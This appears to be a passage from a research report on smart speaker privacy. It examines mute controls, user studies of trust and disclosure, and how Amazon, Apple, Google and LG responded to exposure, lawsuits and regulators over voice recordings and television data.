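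The evidence on Google's speakers is thinner, since it comes from an owner's description rather than a teardown. The Verge Today's *Google home mini mute switch button privacy microphones* describes a two-position switch on the back of the Google Home Mini. The writer says that it cuts off the microphones in hardware and that only flipping it back restores them. Unlike a push button, a switch of this kind shows its setting by its position, even without a light.

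Some devices have only a software mute. Owners of Amazon's Echo Buds mute them from a phone, according to Amazon's *Mute the Microphone on Echo Buds with the Alexa App*. The microphone is on by default and stays on until the owner mutes it or takes out both buds. Amazon promises that muting its speakers cuts power to the microphones, but it seems to offer no such guarantee for its earbuds.

Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, makes a voice device with both a physical mute switch and a mute setting in its app. Nobody can unmute the device from the app while the switch is set to mute, according to Home Assistant's *Muting the device*. The light turns red with either mute, so a person across the room can't tell whether the microphone is off in hardware or only in software.

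Even a genuine hardware mute covers only the microphones in one device. Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device's Microphones On or Off* notes that a muted Echo still accepts voice commands made through the Alexa app or the Alexa Voice Remote. Someone who wants to be sure that no microphone is on would also have to consider their phone and remote.

A shared circuit can make an Echo's red mute light hard to fake. The blue light, which shows that the speaker is sending audio, depends entirely on Amazon's code because the microphones have power even while the speaker waits for its wake word. People outside the company can still check the blue light by comparing it with the traffic on a home network, as Dubois and colleagues did. Such checks are worth making because the Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload near misses with its light off.

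### What makes people believe in a control

Most people will never see a teardown, so they judge a mute control by how it looks and feels. In *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants*, Ahmad, Akter and colleagues (2022) tested which features people find convincing. They asked 261 people in the United States who had used a voice assistant to imagine having a private conversation with a friend in a hotel room that contained one.

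Each participant saw one of six designs. In three, the user muted the microphone with a sliding switch on the device, and in the other three with a button in a phone app. The designs showed that the microphone was off with a light, a message in the app, or a plug that visibly came out of its socket behind a transparent cover. The table gives each group's average, calculated from the team's regression results. The trust and control scores combine answers on scales from 1 to 5.

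| How the user mutes | What shows that the microphone is off | Trust | Sense of control | Ease of use (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Message in the app | 2.5 | 3.3 | 63 |
| Phone app | Light | 2.5 | 3.4 | 59 |
| Phone app | Visible disconnection | 2.6 | 3.2 | 59 |
| Switch on the device | Message in the app | 3.0 | 3.9 | 71 |
| Switch on the device | Light | 3.1 | 3.8 | 75 |
| Switch on the device | Visible disconnection | 3.0 | 3.9 | 66 |

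After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the physical switch raised trust by 0.41 points, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 0.6. It also raised people's sense of control by 0.51 points and ease of use by 10.7 points out of 100. These gains were moderate, and average trust with the switch only reached about the middle of the scale.

The way the device showed that the microphone was off made no significant difference to trust, even though the designs differed a lot in how much they let people check. When the app pulled out the plug, users could see that the microphone was disconnected. They couldn't see this when they slid a switch and read a message in the app, yet they trusted that design more. People seem to assume that a physical switch does what it should, and the researchers conclude that designers must make sure it does, in a way that users or experts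 can verify.

In their comments, 68% of participants who saw a physical switch described it as reliable, while 48% of those who saw an app control called it untrustworthy. "I only trust a hardware switch," one wrote. Several participants doubted the lights, including one who found the light useful but wasn't sure that the microphone was really off.

The study set out to learn about bystanders, but its results may not hold for visitors. Participants imagined that they could operate the control themselves, so they may have paid less attention to the light or the plug. A guest who feels unable to touch the host's speaker can rely only on those cues. Participants also saw only pictures and descriptions, so the study did not test what happens when a real device breaks, lags or is hidden from view.

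### A microphone that the user has to power

Do and colleagues tried to build a microphone that people could check for themselves. They first interviewed ten people who had avoided smart speakers mainly for privacy reasons, and showed them mock-ups of microphones powered by the warmth of a finger, by rubbing, or by light when the user opened a cover. Interviewees worried that a coffee cup might set off the touch version and that rubbing would take too much effort. The team chose the design with the cover.

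The Candid Mic prototype is a small hinged case without a battery. Photodiodes in the base turn light into electricity for a microphone in the lid, through wires that touch at the hinge when the case is open. Closing the case cuts the microphone's power by blocking light from the photodiodes and visibly separating the wires. The microphone sends sound by altering a radio signal from a nearby transmitter, which takes far less power than Wi-Fi. A coloured patch inside turns from magenta to green when it receives power.

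Sixteen people who had privacy concerns about smart speakers tried both Candid Mic and an Echo Dot, in varying order. They rated how confident they were that each microphone could not hear them when muted. Fourteen rated Candid Mic higher, one rated the Echo Dot higher and one rated them equally. The median rating was 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo Dot. Participants were slightly less confident that Candid Mic would hear them when they wanted it to.

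Part of the gap in confidence probably comes from what the researchers explained. Participants could see how Candid Mic disconnects its power, but, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody told them that the Echo Dot has an internal switch for the same purpose. If the Echo Dot's button works as Amazon describes, neither microphone could pick up sound when muted, so the two devices were equally private and differed in what participants could see. The sample was also small and included a disproportionate number of people with a background in computer science.

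The working prototype was too sensitive to its position and to the lighting for people to handle it freely, so the researchers simulated it. A researcher behind a one-way mirror watched the participant open and close the case, a hidden microphone in the room picked up the voice commands, and a concealed battery powered the coloured patch. This is a standard method for testing an unfinished design, and it doesn't spoil the measurement of what people believed. But participants gave high confidence ratings to a device that did not work the way they thought it did.

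A few of them suspected that something like this was possible. One said that even with the wires apart, "potentially it could be deception". Another asked whether the coloured patch might be on a separate circuit from the microphone. In the prototype, two photodiodes power the patch and five others power the microphone. A green patch therefore shows that the case is open and in the light, but does not quite prove that the microphone is on.

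### The price of making a control obvious

Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, turn the idea behind Candid Mic into a general approach to design. They propose that people should be able to switch a sensor on and off with a simple physical action, such as opening a lid, and to perceive whether it is on. The physics of the device should guarantee that this perception is correct. The sensor should start only when someone deliberately starts it, and stop by itself when they have finished.

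Candid Mic does not meet the last condition, because the user has to remember to close it. An earlier prototype from the same research programme, a webcam cover, does better because it turns opaque by itself whenever the webcam's light goes out. The user must press a button to make it clear again. An attacker who ran the camera with its light off would record only the inside of the cover. In a test with 20 people who already covered their webcams, participants trusted it more than a cover they had to move by hand.

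A similar cover for a microphone would be hard to make, because sound passes through cloth, plastic and closed doors. People who distrust the mute button already cut the power by unplugging the speaker, but they then have to plug it in again and wait for it to start up before they can ask for anything. Candid Mic avoids the wait but still requires a free hand for every request, which some of Lau's interviewees disliked about the mute button. The prototype also needs a special radio transmitter and receiver, and it probably would not work in a dark bedroom. Some participants noticed delays or got no response, and others worried that it would break or that its exposed wires would rust.

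Owners may not accept this trade-off, even if others in the home would benefit. Shalawadi, Getschmann and colleagues (2024), in *Manual, Hybrid, and Automatic Privacy Covers for Smart Home Cameras*, showed 90 camera owners videos of three physical covers: one that slid by hand, one that dropped over the lens after use and had to be raised by hand, and one that moved by motor. Ratings tended to favour a camera with no cover. The owners who preferred it were less concerned about privacy, and the researchers found that main users tended to play down the worries of others in the household because they wanted constant recording for security. A voice assistant's owner has a similar reason to leave the microphone on, since a muted assistant can't answer.

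The 2026 proposal deals only with devices that people own and operate themselves. Do and colleagues say that a guest might trust a host more if the host's device was visibly off, but the host would still have to turn it off. Letting the guest turn it off could cause friction. A visible control could at least make a guest's request easier to settle, because both people would see the result.

### Trusted and trustworthy

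A control is trustworthy if it works, but people may distrust one that works or trust one that doesn't. The Echo Flex's mute button appears to cut the power as Amazon says, yet many people would doubt it. People had much more confidence in the simulated Candid Mic than in an Echo Dot, even though a hidden microphone was used in its place.

A company that wants to reassure customers has more reason to work on winning their trust than on deserving it, since customers can't see whether it is deserved. Slashdot's *Why Amazon's Echo Shines an Ominous Red Light* (2020) quotes Miriam Daniel, an Amazon vice president, who defended the bright red light by saying it gives people "a sense of comfort". That comfort is justified if the mute button does cut power to the microphones, but the light would be just as comforting if it didn't.

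Even a mute button that works and reassures people doesn't reduce recording unless they press it, and the users Lau and colleagues interviewed rarely did. The experiments by Ahmad's and Do's teams measured what people believed about a microphone but didn't count what it recorded, so they can't show that the designs people trusted most would reduce recording.

Reassurance might even increase what a device collects. Ahmad and colleagues describe a "control paradox", in which people accept greater risks when they feel in charge, as when they feel safer driving than flying although driving is more dangerous. Earlier research found that people who felt they had more control over their private information were more likely to share it. Someone who likes the switch on their speaker might therefore buy a second speaker for the bedroom, or talk more freely near it and forget to use the switch. Ahmad's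 team did not test this, and the effect might be small, but it means that greater trust does not necessarily improve privacy.

A dishonest manufacturer could also exploit people's faith in physical controls. Do and colleagues call this "privacy theater", meaning a showy control that barely improves privacy. Their example is a version of Candid Mic with a hidden component that stores enough charge to keep the microphone running after the user closes the case, even though the wires visibly come apart. Most buyers could not detect this by looking, so someone still needs to open and examine a device even when its disconnection is visible.

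They suggest separating the company that makes the microphone from the company that wants the recordings. A smart speaker would come without a microphone, and the buyer would add one from another manufacturer, which could compete on privacy. That manufacturer would have less to gain from secret listening and more to lose if a teardown exposed it. Like all the controls in the 2026 proposal, this arrangement would address only collection. The speaker company would still receive whatever people said while the microphone was on and decide how long to keep it.

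## Does knowing what the device does change what people do?

Owners can limit what a speaker company receives and keeps by muting the microphone, deleting recordings or changing a setting. Most transparency remedies rely on owners doing this once they learn what the device does. Less research has examined whether they do than whether people notice a light or trust a mute button. The most direct test dates from August 2026 and covers smart-home devices, including smart speakers.

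### Showing owners their devices' traffic

Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, let owners see which companies their devices contact. They ran a field study with real traffic and an experiment with simulated traffic.

In the field study, owners installed IoT Inspector, a free program that monitors a home network. It lists the servers each device contacts, how often it contacts them and which countries they are in, but does not read what the device sends. Owners could tick a box beside any connection they would want to block, but ticking it did not stop the traffic.

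The participants came from the program's waiting list and were unpaid. Of the 152 who completed the first questionnaire, only 35 completed a second after at least five minutes with the report. Those who dropped out had answered the first questionnaire similarly to those who stayed. Even so, people who install a network monitor and then finish an unpaid survey are unlikely to be typical owners.

After seeing the report, 28 of the 35 participants agreed to some degree that it confirmed most of their expectations. But many had low expectations beforehand, when 15 disagreed that their devices kept their best interests in mind when handling personal data, 11 agreed and 9 were neutral. So at least 8 of the 28 already distrusted their devices.

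Khatun and colleagues treat the answer as a sign of confirmed trust. People who gave higher answers were more satisfied, meaning they thought the benefits of their devices made up for the privacy risks. More satisfied people were more willing to keep their devices and less interested in blocking connections. These are correlations among 35 people, with one question for each attitude and no comparison group, so they can't show that the report changed anyone's mind. In the experiment, the question about confirmed expectations also fitted poorly with the other trust questions, and the team dropped it.

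For the experiment, the researchers paid 132 US adults who owned a smart speaker, television or camera. Each participant named the device they used most, watched a progress bar while their network was supposedly analysed, and then saw a report on that device. The researchers explained afterwards that the report was fictitious. Every report showed the device uploading 842 kilobytes to its manufacturer. It also showed uploads to advertising-related companies, which totalled 90 kilobytes for some participants and 1.2 megabytes, about 13 times as much, for the others.

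The amount of advertising traffic had no significant effect on people's concern about data collection, their satisfaction or their intention to keep the device. If anything, those who saw the heavy traffic were slightly more satisfied and slightly less concerned. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect but probably not a large one. People's views before the report predicted most of their views after it.

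The heavy-traffic report weakened the link between people's intentions to keep the device before and after reading it. The evidence for this is weak, because chance alone would produce such a result about once in 24 tries and the team tested six outcomes. A similar result for people's confidence in using their devices was stronger, but confidence is not a measure of privacy.

Of the 65 people who saw a report of heavy advertising traffic, 39 said the practices matched their expectations, as did 38 of the 65 who saw light traffic. Their explanations differed, however. In the light-traffic group, 16 people had expected worse and were relieved, compared with 4 in the heavy-traffic group. Across both groups, 41 said the report matched what they already knew, and 15 described the data sharing as normal or unavoidable. Twelve people expressed distrust after the heavy-traffic report, compared with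 7 after the light-traffic one.

Everyone in the experiment received one of two disclosures. If learning about any advertising traffic changes people's minds, both groups would have changed, and comparing them would not have shown the effect. The before-and-after answers can't establish the effect either, because people may answer differently just from being asked twice, as in the student survey by Manikonda and colleagues.

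The experiment, like the field study, measured only whether people said they wanted to block, not whether they did. The team's comparison of the two reports covers six attitudes and intentions but not blocking. The strongest predictor of wanting to block was how much people worried about data collection before they saw anything, so the report may mainly have let worried people express a concern they already had. Google partly funded the research, and the researchers say this had no influence on the work.

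Khatun and colleagues conclude that people become less satisfied when a tool reveals unexpected practices, and then less inclined to keep the device. This is plausible, but it rests on correlations. The study randomly varied only the amount of advertising traffic, which did not have that effect.

### Six weeks with a display in the living room

A few minutes with a report may be too little time to change a habit. *Informing the Design of Privacy-Empowering Tools for the Connected Home* (2020) describes a longer trial that Seymour had already run with another team. They built Aretha, a small computer with a screen that took over as the household's Wi-Fi point and displayed which companies each device was contacting. Three households kept it for six weeks. For the first two weeks it only displayed traffic, and for the next two it added short lessons on how and why devices send data. In the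 last two weeks, people could also use simple menus to block traffic between a particular device and a particular company.

The households became clearly more aware of their devices' traffic. They first asked who was receiving the data, and later what the devices sent and why. But they blocked very little. Aretha had recorded 428 destinations in 41 jurisdictions, most of them companies the participants had never heard of, and they felt they would have to judge each one separately. The display also didn't show which connections were safe to block. After one participant blocked a company and the comments disappeared from YouTube videos, he was reluctant to block anything else.

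People changed other habits instead. One man looked up the companies shown on the screen and decided not to buy from those whose conduct he disliked. Another family discussed how their daughter shared online accounts and proposed a spare email address for signing up to apps. These changes could affect what companies learn about them. None of the changes concerned voice recordings, although two of the three households owned an Alexa device. Aretha could not have helped much with recordings, because it did not inspect the contents of the traffic and so could not show when a speaker sent speech.

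The display may also have directed attention to the wrong destinations. On average, three destinations accounted for 74% of a household's traffic, but participants worried more about unfamiliar names than about large companies such as Google and Facebook. An Alexa owner's recordings go to Amazon, which is also a familiar name.

The three households were interested volunteers, too few to show how common any reaction is. But they suggest why someone might know more and still not use the controls. A person who blocks a connection risks breaking something the family uses, may not find out until later, and then has to work out which block caused it.

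### Choosing apps for an assistant that always listens

Liu and Malkin (2022), in *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores*, recorded what people chose as well as what they said they wanted. They made up a voice assistant called ALVA, which listens all the time without a wake word, and built a working mock app store for it with 18 apps, such as a calendar and a baby monitor. They asked 214 people to install whatever they would use if someone gave them the device.

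ALVA came in three versions. In one, every app could hear everything the microphone picked up. In another, an app could hear only speech on its own topic, such as travel for a flight-booking app. In the third, ALVA passed speech to an app only when the app needed that speech to work. Each participant read about one version, answered questions to check that they understood it, and chose apps. They then did the same with a different version.

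| Average number of apps installed | Apps hear everything | Apps hear their own topic | Apps get speech only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, everyone | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Second round, everyone | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Second round, people who opened any app's permissions | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Second round, people who never did | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

In the first round, people with the unprotected version had just learned that every app would hear everything in the room, yet they installed about as many apps as people with a protected version. In the second round, those with the unprotected version installed significantly fewer. Liu and Malkin suggest that switching versions drew attention to privacy, or that people could judge one version only by comparing it with another. An owner with one speaker at home is in a situation closer to the first round, with no other version to compare.

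Only 29% of participants ever opened an app's permissions, and the differences between versions were statistically clear only in that group. But 57% of all participants gave privacy as the reason they preferred one version, so many of those who skipped the permissions evidently cared about privacy. The researchers blame the design of the permission screen more than indifference.

Participants' choices had no consequences, since ALVA does not exist and nobody's speech was sent anywhere. The experiment varied the protections but gave every participant an explanation, so it tests whether people respond to what they are told, not whether telling them is better than saying nothing. A protected version that attracts more apps could even expose more speech in total, depending on how well the protections work.

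### Muting, reviewing and deleting

Surveys give some idea of how many owners use the controls they already have. The answers depend heavily on the question.

| Study | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Manikonda and colleagues | 51 US students | 47% mute the microphone |
| Lau and colleagues | 17 US users, interviewed | 2 use the mute button |
| Malkin and colleagues | 116 US owners | About 5% mention muting to protect their privacy, and another 4% unplugging |
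| Malkin and colleagues | The same 116 owners | 8% have ever deleted a recording |
| Ammari and colleagues, as reported by Carnegie Mellon | Voice assistant users, 2019 | 11% have deleted their device history |

The students' 47% is far above the other figures for muting, probably because the researchers asked them directly whether they muted. The students also gave reasons besides privacy, such as background conversations and the device responding unprompted. Owners in the Malkin survey had to think of muting themselves when answering an open question about how they protected their privacy, and only 18.6% described taking any step.

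*Privacy and Smart Speakers*, a survey of Echo and Google Home owners in Britain, found that protective behaviour was uncommon and that concern about privacy only partly explained who did it. The owners' most pronounced concerns were about third parties, such as contractors who listen to recordings.

Muting and unplugging were common among the 16 Saudi users in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, who completed a week of diaries, maps and written scenarios before their interviews. Some also avoided sensitive subjects near the speaker or moved it to a bedroom. About half checked their logs or adjusted settings. The others did not know how or found it too hard, and one complained that "there are too many choices". The materials included privacy questions throughout, so these users probably reported more precautions than they would have otherwise. The sample is also too small to estimate how common these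 habits are among Saudi owners or owners elsewhere.

Some of these users had acted in response to an incident rather than a notice. One described a speaker activating during a private conversation, which the user paused until the device was off. Another household now turns the assistant off for private conversations, after getting recommendations that seemed to reflect what people had said nearby. False activations had also unsettled some American owners. Such incidents happen at home, concern something people have just said, and make it obvious how to respond.

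The log of recordings is the most detailed disclosure that owners have, but they mostly look at it for reasons other than privacy. When Malkin and colleagues asked people what prompted them to look, most said curiosity, and others wanted to see what Alexa had misheard. Two thirds of those who knew about the log had looked at it occasionally, but only about 3% of the whole sample did so regularly. More than half of those who had used it had found recordings of other people. Only four had ever discussed such a recording with somebody else, and three of those cases involved children.

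The same survey allows a rough test of how much knowledge matters. Of the 116 owners, 51 knew about the page, 28 knew that they could delete recordings there, 9 had done so and 1 did so regularly. If all the owners had known they could delete recordings and had behaved like those 28, about 37 would have deleted something, four times as many as actually did. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who find such a feature unprompted are likely to be more interested in it. Even at 37, two thirds of owners would have deleted nothing, and almost nobody would have deleted recordings regularly.

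Those who knew and had not deleted anything said they saw no need, and one called the household's requests "extremely mundane". That judgement is reasonable for a weather request, but less clearly so for recordings they had not listened to. When the researchers played owners five of their own recordings, 44.8% would have deleted at least one. Later, 23.8% said they planned to take some step to protect their privacy because of what they had learned from the survey, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

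The effort of changing a setting also matters. According to the Carnegie Mellon page, reaching the setting that stopped the assistant from saving recordings in 2020 took five steps for Siri on an iPhone, six for Google Assistant and seven for Alexa. The two speakers in the test mostly responded to spoken requests by referring the user to the app or a web address.

### Resignation

Some owners know what their devices do and dislike it, but do nothing because they think nothing would help. One participant in the experiment by Khatun and colleagues said the report was as expected, since all smart devices abuse people's data and users are "almost never given a choice". On a questionnaire, this answer counts as a match with expectations. Of the 15 people who gave similarly resigned answers, 11 had seen the heavy advertising traffic. This is consistent with worse news making people more resigned,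 but the group is too small to prove it.

The man who researched companies on Aretha's screen had started out in a similar mood. He said of his data that "it's just out of control now", and suggested that an independent organisation could ask companies to delete it on people's behalf. His own list had 218 companies. For someone in his position, another disclosure adds work without making any of it easier.

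People may also assume that they have already agreed. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes a study in which Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans extracts from privacy policies about Facebook's facial recognition and Google's scanning of emails. Some read vague wording and others an explicit account, but the wording made no measurable difference. Either way, many participants found the practices highly intrusive and believed that they had authorised them. A smart speaker owner who makes the same assumption has little reason to look for a setting.

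Resignation makes owners' attitudes a poor guide to the effect of transparency. Owners who are satisfied or unsurprised may approve of what the device does, or they may have stopped expecting better. Khatun and colleagues propose treating these two groups differently, for example by prompting resigned owners to consider whether what they expect is also acceptable to them, and what they could do about it. They did not test such a prompt.

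### Notices tested elsewhere

Controlled tests of privacy notices outside the home have mostly had discouraging results. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the usual advice for making notices work, such as clear headings, concrete examples and readable type. They ran an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, which claimed to support research on treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, respondents saw either a blank screen, as a control, or one of six versions of the same privacy policy that followed the advice to varying degrees.

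The policy was deliberately alarming, saying that the researchers would sell the data, pass it to insurance companies and take little care of it. The improved versions did not affect how well people understood their rights or how much they revealed. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton said. The group that had seen a blank screen was also very pleased.

This test included a group that saw no disclosure, which the smart-home experiment lacked, and it recorded what people revealed rather than what they said they would reveal. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that mandatory disclosure fails, so the two researchers circulated their paper before collecting the data to guard against suspicion that they had found what they wanted. The test has limited relevance to smart speakers because respondents encountered the policy only once, on the way into a survey they had already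 decided to take, and their only control was to stop answering.

Defenders of disclosure reply that a badly timed notice is a poor test of whether disclosure works. People who have started a task want to finish it, as Herakovic's participants did when they pressed "Next" through the installation screens. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a literature review by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British group that applies behavioural research to policy, lists timely prompts and just-in-time explanations as promising. It also lists summaries, shorter texts and icons, several of which resemble the advice that made no difference in the sexual health survey.

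A voice assistant has more chances to give a good notice than a web survey does, because it stays in the home for years. It could explain a false activation right after it happens, while the owner still remembers the conversation. Liu and Malkin also doubt that installation is the right moment, and point out that smartphones have moved from asking for permissions when an app is installed to asking while it is in use. But companies can also time requests to their own advantage, as when Alexa asks aloud for consent in the middle of a task.

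The reply about timing is reasonable, but it remains a hypothesis for smart speakers because the published studies do not show that a well-timed notice changes what owners do with their recordings.

### From disclosure to outcome

A disclosure that relies on the device's owner can change what a company records or keeps only if the owner sees it, understands it, cares about what it says and acts on it, and the action works. The table gives a measured figure for each step where one exists.

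| What has to happen | Nearest measured figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People see it | 29% opened any app's permissions | Liu and Malkin, 214 people in a simulated app store |
| They understand it | 3 of 13 knew afterwards that the speaker collects data when somebody uses the wake word | Herakovic, people who had never owned a smart speaker |
| They care about it | 44.8% would delete at least one recording | Malkin and colleagues, 116 owners who had just heard five of their own |
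| They act | 8% had ever deleted a recording | Malkin and colleagues, the same owners, before the survey |
| The action works | No figure for households | |

Multiplying these figures would be wrong because they describe different people doing different things, and the step in one row is often not required for the step in the next. For example, the owners who wanted to delete a recording had not needed to find it or understand a notice, because the researchers showed them the recording. People who open a permissions screen are also likely to care more than average, so many of those lost at that step would probably have been lost at a later one anyway.

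How many people see a disclosure depends most on its form. People using a computer noticed its webcam light far more often than phone users noticed an Android dot during hidden microphone use. The Behavioural Insights Team reports estimates ranging from under 1% to roughly 20% for the share of people who open written terms and privacy policies. It also depends on who is present when the disclosure appears. Of the 19 people Meng and colleagues interviewed, only one had both bought and set up their own speaker, so a label or a setup notice would have missed most of the others.

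There is no household figure for whether privacy actions work, and their effectiveness varies. An Echo's mute button appears to cut power to the microphones, whereas deleting a recording from Alexa's history leaves other records behind. Deleting a few embarrassing recordings also barely changes a history that typically contains more than a thousand. On-device speech processing kept audio from Amazon, but few people used the option and the company withdrew it in 2025.

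Changing the default avoids most of these obstacles. If a company deletes recordings after a month unless the owner objects, the owner doesn't have to see, understand or do anything. Malkin and colleagues thought Google's automatic deletion was unlikely to have much effect unless it was on by default.

### The trial nobody has run

None of these studies randomly assigned owners to receive a disclosure or not and then measured what their speakers recorded and what the company kept. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, although it would not be technically difficult.

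To test whether information changes what people do, a study could randomly assign households that already own a smart speaker to three groups. The first would get no new information. The second would get a monthly message stating how many recordings the speaker had made, how many seemed to be mistakes, and how long the company would keep them. The third would get the same message with a button that turned on automatic deletion. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the information has an effect by itself. Comparing the last two would show how much the effort of finding a setting holds people back.

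The main results would come from the recording history. Researchers would measure the number of recordings, their total length, and how many were still stored after six months. They would count false activations separately from requests, because the two can change for different reasons. Muting the speaker during television programmes would reduce false activations, while a household that became uneasy and stopped using the speaker would have fewer recordings of both kinds and would gain privacy only by giving up a product it had bought. Researchers could also ask about trust and concern, but the answers would be secondary.

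A trial would need roughly 490 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth drop in stored recordings at the usual 5% significance level. This estimate, 15.7 × (2,076 ÷ 370)², uses figures from the Malkin survey, where the median number of recordings was 1,850, a fifth of which is 370, and the standard deviation was 2,076. Comparing each household with its own earlier record would reduce the number needed, perhaps by a lot. Households that ignored the follow-up questions would still count, because their recording histories would supply the result. In the field study by Khatun and colleagues, 117 of the 152 people who started were left out of the analysis because they did not complete the later questionnaire.

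Outside researchers would find it hardest to measure people's behavior without also informing them. They would need permission to read a household's recording history, and asking for it would reveal that the history exists, which many owners do not know, even to participants who were not sent a message. Amazon or Google could avoid this problem by testing messages on its own customers. Either company could also measure things that owners' histories do not show, such as how many recordings went to human reviewers and what remained on its servers after a deletion.

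## Does disclosure change what companies do?

Few owners read a privacy policy or check their recordings, but disclosure can still put pressure on a company because reporters, researchers and regulators read what it publishes about its data practices. They can compare this with what the device does and publicise anything customers would object to. Regulators can also punish a company whose account is false. This matters especially in the United States, where the FTC can act against a deceptive statement about data even when no law restricts the practice itself.

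Justin Brookman, who now directs technology policy at the magazine Consumer Reports, made a version of this argument about televisions in *Eroding Trust* in 2013. He wanted the details of a product's data practices to be available somewhere, and criticised LG's policy as too vague.

Samsung provided an early test in February 2015, when reporters noticed a warning in the privacy policy for its televisions. If owners said anything sensitive while using voice recognition, the set would capture it and send it to a third party. After an outcry, Samsung reworded the policy and named the speech company that received the audio. Security testers then found that some sets sent speech without encryption, and Samsung promised an update. But its televisions kept sending speech to an outside company. EPIC, the privacy group that later complained about Google's hidden microphone, asked the FTC to stop the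 practice. EPIC argued in its *Samsung "SmartTV" Complaint* that privacy notices did not diminish the harm.

### Human review after 2019

The 2019 reports that staff listened to recordings gave the largest companies the same bad publicity within a few months, but they responded differently.

| Company | What it did in August and September 2019 | What an owner had to do to avoid human review |
|---|---|---|
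| Apple | Apologised, stopped keeping Siri audio by default, and limited review to its own employees | Nothing |
| Google | Stopped reviewing audio unless the owner confirmed the setting that saved it | Nothing |
| Amazon | Continued, with a clearer setting for opting out | Find the setting and change it |
| Microsoft | Continued, and rewrote its privacy statement to say that people might listen | Stop using the feature |

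Apple and Google made changes that protected even owners who never heard about the reports. Microsoft corrected its statement but continued the practice, which a law requiring only disclosure would allow.

Google faced pressure from a regulator as well as from publicity. On 1 August 2019 Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings to impose a three-month ban on Google having people review recordings, and Google told the authority that it had paused the work across the European Union. Information about the reviews had come from leaks, mostly by contractors who did the listening, rather than from anything the companies had published. The episode is good evidence that exposure can change a practice, but weaker evidence about the effect of privacy policies, which had not told readers plainly that people listened.

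### Amazon and children's recordings

The clearest case of a company paying for a false statement about a voice assistant ended on 31 May 2023, when Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The US Justice Department, acting for the FTC, had accused Amazon of breaking its promise that parents could delete their children's Alexa recordings. The government said Amazon kept the recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes kept the transcripts even when a parent asked for deletion. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon denied breaking the law.

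Outsiders had raised the issue four years earlier, in May 2019, when a coalition led by the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, a US advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate the children's version of the Echo Dot. Amazon replied to Senator Coons about retention that summer. This is roughly how disclosure is supposed to work, though the process was slow.

The settlement required Amazon to delete inactive child profiles and certain recordings and location data, and barred it from improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete. The ban mattered because children speak differently from adults, so their recordings are useful for training speech software. Amazon also had to tell customers about the case and explain its retention practices.

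The penalty was small, at less than half an hour of Amazon's 2022 sales of $514 billion. The government's case relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) as well as the false promise. COPPA requires companies to delete a child's data when a parent asks, and its rules limit how long they may keep it. If Amazon had told parents that it would keep the transcripts, it could have avoided the deception charge but would still have violated COPPA. No equivalent federal law covers recordings of adults in general.

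### The settlements over false activations

Apple and Google settled American class actions over recordings made without a wake word. Customers had sued in 2019, after the reports about human review, and could cite the companies' own assurances that recording began only when someone activated the assistant.

Apple agreed at the end of 2024 to pay $95 million, about nine hours of profit, to settle a lawsuit over Siri recordings. Owners could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. It also agreed to confirm that it had deleted Siri recordings from before October 2019, and to publish an explanation of how customers can choose to share audio. The agreement did not limit how often Siri may wake by mistake.

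Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million, subject to court approval, and denied wrongdoing. It had changed its rules on human review long before then.

These cases show that a company's description of its wake word can have legal consequences. But the main changes in practice came in 2019, years before either company paid. A company can also guard against the next lawsuit by accurately warning customers about false activations in its terms, without reducing how much the device records.

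### What open disclosure did not stop

Amazon removed the option to process Alexa requests on the device in March 2025, about two weeks after emailing the affected customers. It said that newer generative AI features needed the computing power of its cloud. It also switched those customers to a setting that deletes recordings after processing. Reporters covered the change widely.

Amazon went ahead with the change anyway. It had told customers, so nobody could easily accuse it of deceiving them. Owners could accept the new terms, stop speaking to the device or replace it. Companies usually back down after publicity because of lost sales, a regulator's attention or embarrassment, but none of these was strong enough here. Amazon probably did not expect to lose many sales, because very few customers had used the option.

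Advance notice had some value in this case because it gave owners time to unplug an Echo before the change, and a secret removal would have been worse. But it did not affect what Amazon received from owners who kept using theirs.

### LG's televisions

Researchers have exposed LG's data practices several times since 2013, with mixed results. That year a British blogger known as DoctorBeet found that his LG television reported his channel changes to the company. The televisions also sent the names of files on USB drives, according to EPIC's *TechnoSports* (2026). LG then admitted that its sets sent viewing information even when the owner had turned the function off. It said its servers did not keep the data and promised a software update to fix the problem, Digital Trends reported.

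The later disputes mostly concern automatic content recognition (ACR), software that identifies the programme on screen by matching a fingerprint of it against a database, usually for advertising. Texas sued LG and four other television makers over it. National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) reports that LG settled in May, agreeing to show a pop-up explanation on its sets, publish it online and offer a simple way to opt out. FOX 26 Houston's *LG to alert smart TV users of data collection* describes a stronger promise, that LG would stop using ACR to collect viewing data without informed consent. This is stronger because an opt-out alone would let LG collect data from everyone who ignored the pop-up.

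LG acted faster in July 2026 on another problem. The security company Spur had found television apps containing residential proxy software, which routes strangers' internet traffic through the owner's home connection. LG announced that it was removing such software from its app store, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). LG was acting against other companies' apps, and probably gave up much less than it would by restricting its own advertising data. Spur's Trevor Sutter argued that a single consent prompt in a television app was no substitute for "ongoing control, and platform oversight".

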